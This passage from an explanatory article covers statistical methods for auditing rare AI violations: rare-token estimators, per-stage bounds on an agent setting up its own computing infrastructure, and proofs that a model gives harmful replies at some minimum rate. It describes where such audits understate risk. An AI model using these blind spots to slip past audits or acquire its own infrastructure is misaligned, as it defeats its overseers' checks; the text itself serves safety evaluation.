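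The combinations are valid evidence only if the two parts vary independently. Suppose the model picks the target token when two quantities are both high, and each is high for one input in 1,000. The model then picks the token for one input in a million if the quantities are independent, one in 1,000 if they are always high together, and none if they are never high together. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of about one in a million in all three cases. On the actual models, Parulekar and Liu found that this method tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

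The GA-AMLS method divides the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then copies the survivors, changes them at random without letting them fall below the level already reached, and repeats until some of them produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fractions that reach each new level, so if one state in ten reaches each of six levels, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Errors multiply too, so if every fraction is 20% too low, the final estimate is about a quarter of the true value.

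GA-AMLS draws simulated states from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the model's real states. If the fit is poor in the tail, the estimate can be far off, and some of the simulated states may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu traced several severe underestimates to a poor fit.

They tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers, for which Wu and Hilton had measured reference rates on 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion. GA-AMLS was less biased than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. The recombination method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, because it usually overestimated. Across the methods, errors varied between tokens by factors ranging from about 4 to more than 1,000.

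Even the reference rates are uncertain for events this rare. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its measured rate is almost half the rate.

Parulekar and Liu describe their method as estimation rather than certification, and recommend using it alongside other evidence. An auditor needs access to the model's internal states and final layer to use it. The experiments didn't include current large models or violations that take a whole reply to recognise, so she can't assume that the results hold for either.

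### Multiplying bounds over the steps of a task

Some violations require several steps. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, might have to pass four stages to set up its own computing infrastructure. An auditor can test each stage separately by starting the agent ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of that stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an October 2026 preprint by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, examines what she can conclude if the agent fails all 40 runs.

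If the agent passes each stage with probability p, all 40 runs fail with probability (1 − p)^40, which drops below 2.5% once p is above 8.8%. The auditor can therefore say with 97.5% confidence that the chance of passing all four stages is at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. If the stages differ in difficulty, the same calculation gives a smaller upper bound. She would need about 61,000 complete runs of the task, all failures, to get the one-in-16,600 bound without testing the stages separately.

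Multiplying the stages' success rates takes far fewer runs because the product of small probabilities is much smaller than any one of them, which is also why two independent program versions seem so reliable. The method requires that the agent's success rate from the prepared state at each stage is at least as high as its success rate at that stage in use, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the audit doesn't test it. They also assume that the agent can't skip a stage or find another route to the goal.

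Suppose starting conditions determine whether the agent passes every stage or none, and it passes every stage in 5% of attempts at the whole task. If each of the auditor's 40 test runs starts under fresh conditions, there is a 13% chance that all 40 will fail. She would then report a limit of one in 16,600 for something that happens one time in 20. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates built from separate stages can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

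The risk over many attempts also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four stages, and the agent passes each stage 1% of the time and makes 100 attempts, each at one stage. If every failure sends it back to the start, it must pass all four stages in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps the stages it has passed, it needs only four successes in the 100 attempts, and its chance is 1.8%.

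Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to published results for two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each of which had failed all 40 runs on one four-stage task. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The answer is ten if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If failure erases all progress, it rises to 169 by a simple formula or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. These guarantees hold for agents that meet the assumptions. The auditor doesn't need access to the weights, but she must be able to start the agent from each prepared state.

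When any step can break the rule, the combined bound is weaker than the bound for each step. If the chance of a violation is at most 0.01% on each turn of a conversation, whatever came before, the chance over 50 turns can be as high as about 0.5%. An auditor who wants a limit of 0.01% for the whole conversation therefore needs a limit of about 0.0002% for each turn, which takes about 1.5 million clean replies.

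### Proving that a violation is possible

If an auditor can see the probabilities a model assigns to its next token, she can multiply them to get the probability of any reply. Nazeri and colleagues use this to prove a lower limit on how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. Suppose the model opens with a certain word 1% of the time, follows it with a second word 2% of the time, and those two words already break the rule. Then at least 0.02% of its replies to that prompt are violations. Finding other harmful openings raises the limit, because the auditor can add their probabilities.

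A computer search selects which partial replies to extend, based on their probability and on whether the model's internal states resemble those for harmful replies. If that guidance is poor, the search finds fewer violations and the limit is lower but still valid. No confidence level is needed, because only violations the search has found count towards the limit.

In one experiment on the model Llama 3.2 3B, a search that used 1,000 tokens proved that the chance of a harmful reply to a particular prompt was at least six in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no violations and gave an upper limit of 4.9%. The true rate could lie anywhere between these limits, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude.

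The lower limit can prove that a model gives unsafe replies at or above some rate, but it can't prove that the model is safe. If the search finds no unsafe replies, the lower limit is zero. To prove a low upper limit in the same way, the auditor would have to find harmless replies that account for nearly all of the probability, which is impractical when replies are long.

The proof also depends on the test for a violation. In several of the experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of a few listed words, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted too.

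### How to test these methods

The most direct test would be to forecast violation rates for systems whose true rates someone else can measure. The forecasters would publish their figures first, so that they couldn't adjust the method to fit the answers. To check a forecast of one in a million, testers would need about ten million queries to expect ten violations, which would take a week at 1,000 requests a minute. If they saw exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per million. That many queries is far beyond the budget of a single audit, but could be worthwhile for testing a method that many auditors would use.

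Testers should design some of the systems to break the method's assumptions. They could plant some violations that depend on a rare phrase and others that become gradually more likely from prompt to prompt. They could also build agents whose successes at different stages have a common cause. A method that works only on the gradual violations might still be useful, but an auditor would need to know about this limitation before relying on a low forecast.

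Each method would also have to state an upper limit on the violation rate, so that testers could count how often the true rate was above it. If the limit held for all 59 independently chosen systems, the clean-sample formula would let testers say with 95% confidence that the method's limit is too low for less than 5% of systems like those. A test on 59 small models from 2024 would not justify the same claim about a new and much larger model.

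Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in service. A developer could record a forecast at launch and compare it with the violations found in the first billion requests, if its staff or software could recognise violations reliably. The comparison would test whether the method still works when users change their behaviour in response to the model, which Jones and colleagues did not study.

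Such tests can't cover every rate that matters. After 4.3 billion runs on very small models, the reference figures for one-in-a-billion events were still rough. Nobody can run enough queries to check a forecast of one in a trillion, so trusting it requires some other reason to believe the assumption holds at rates that low, such as a proof about the system's code.
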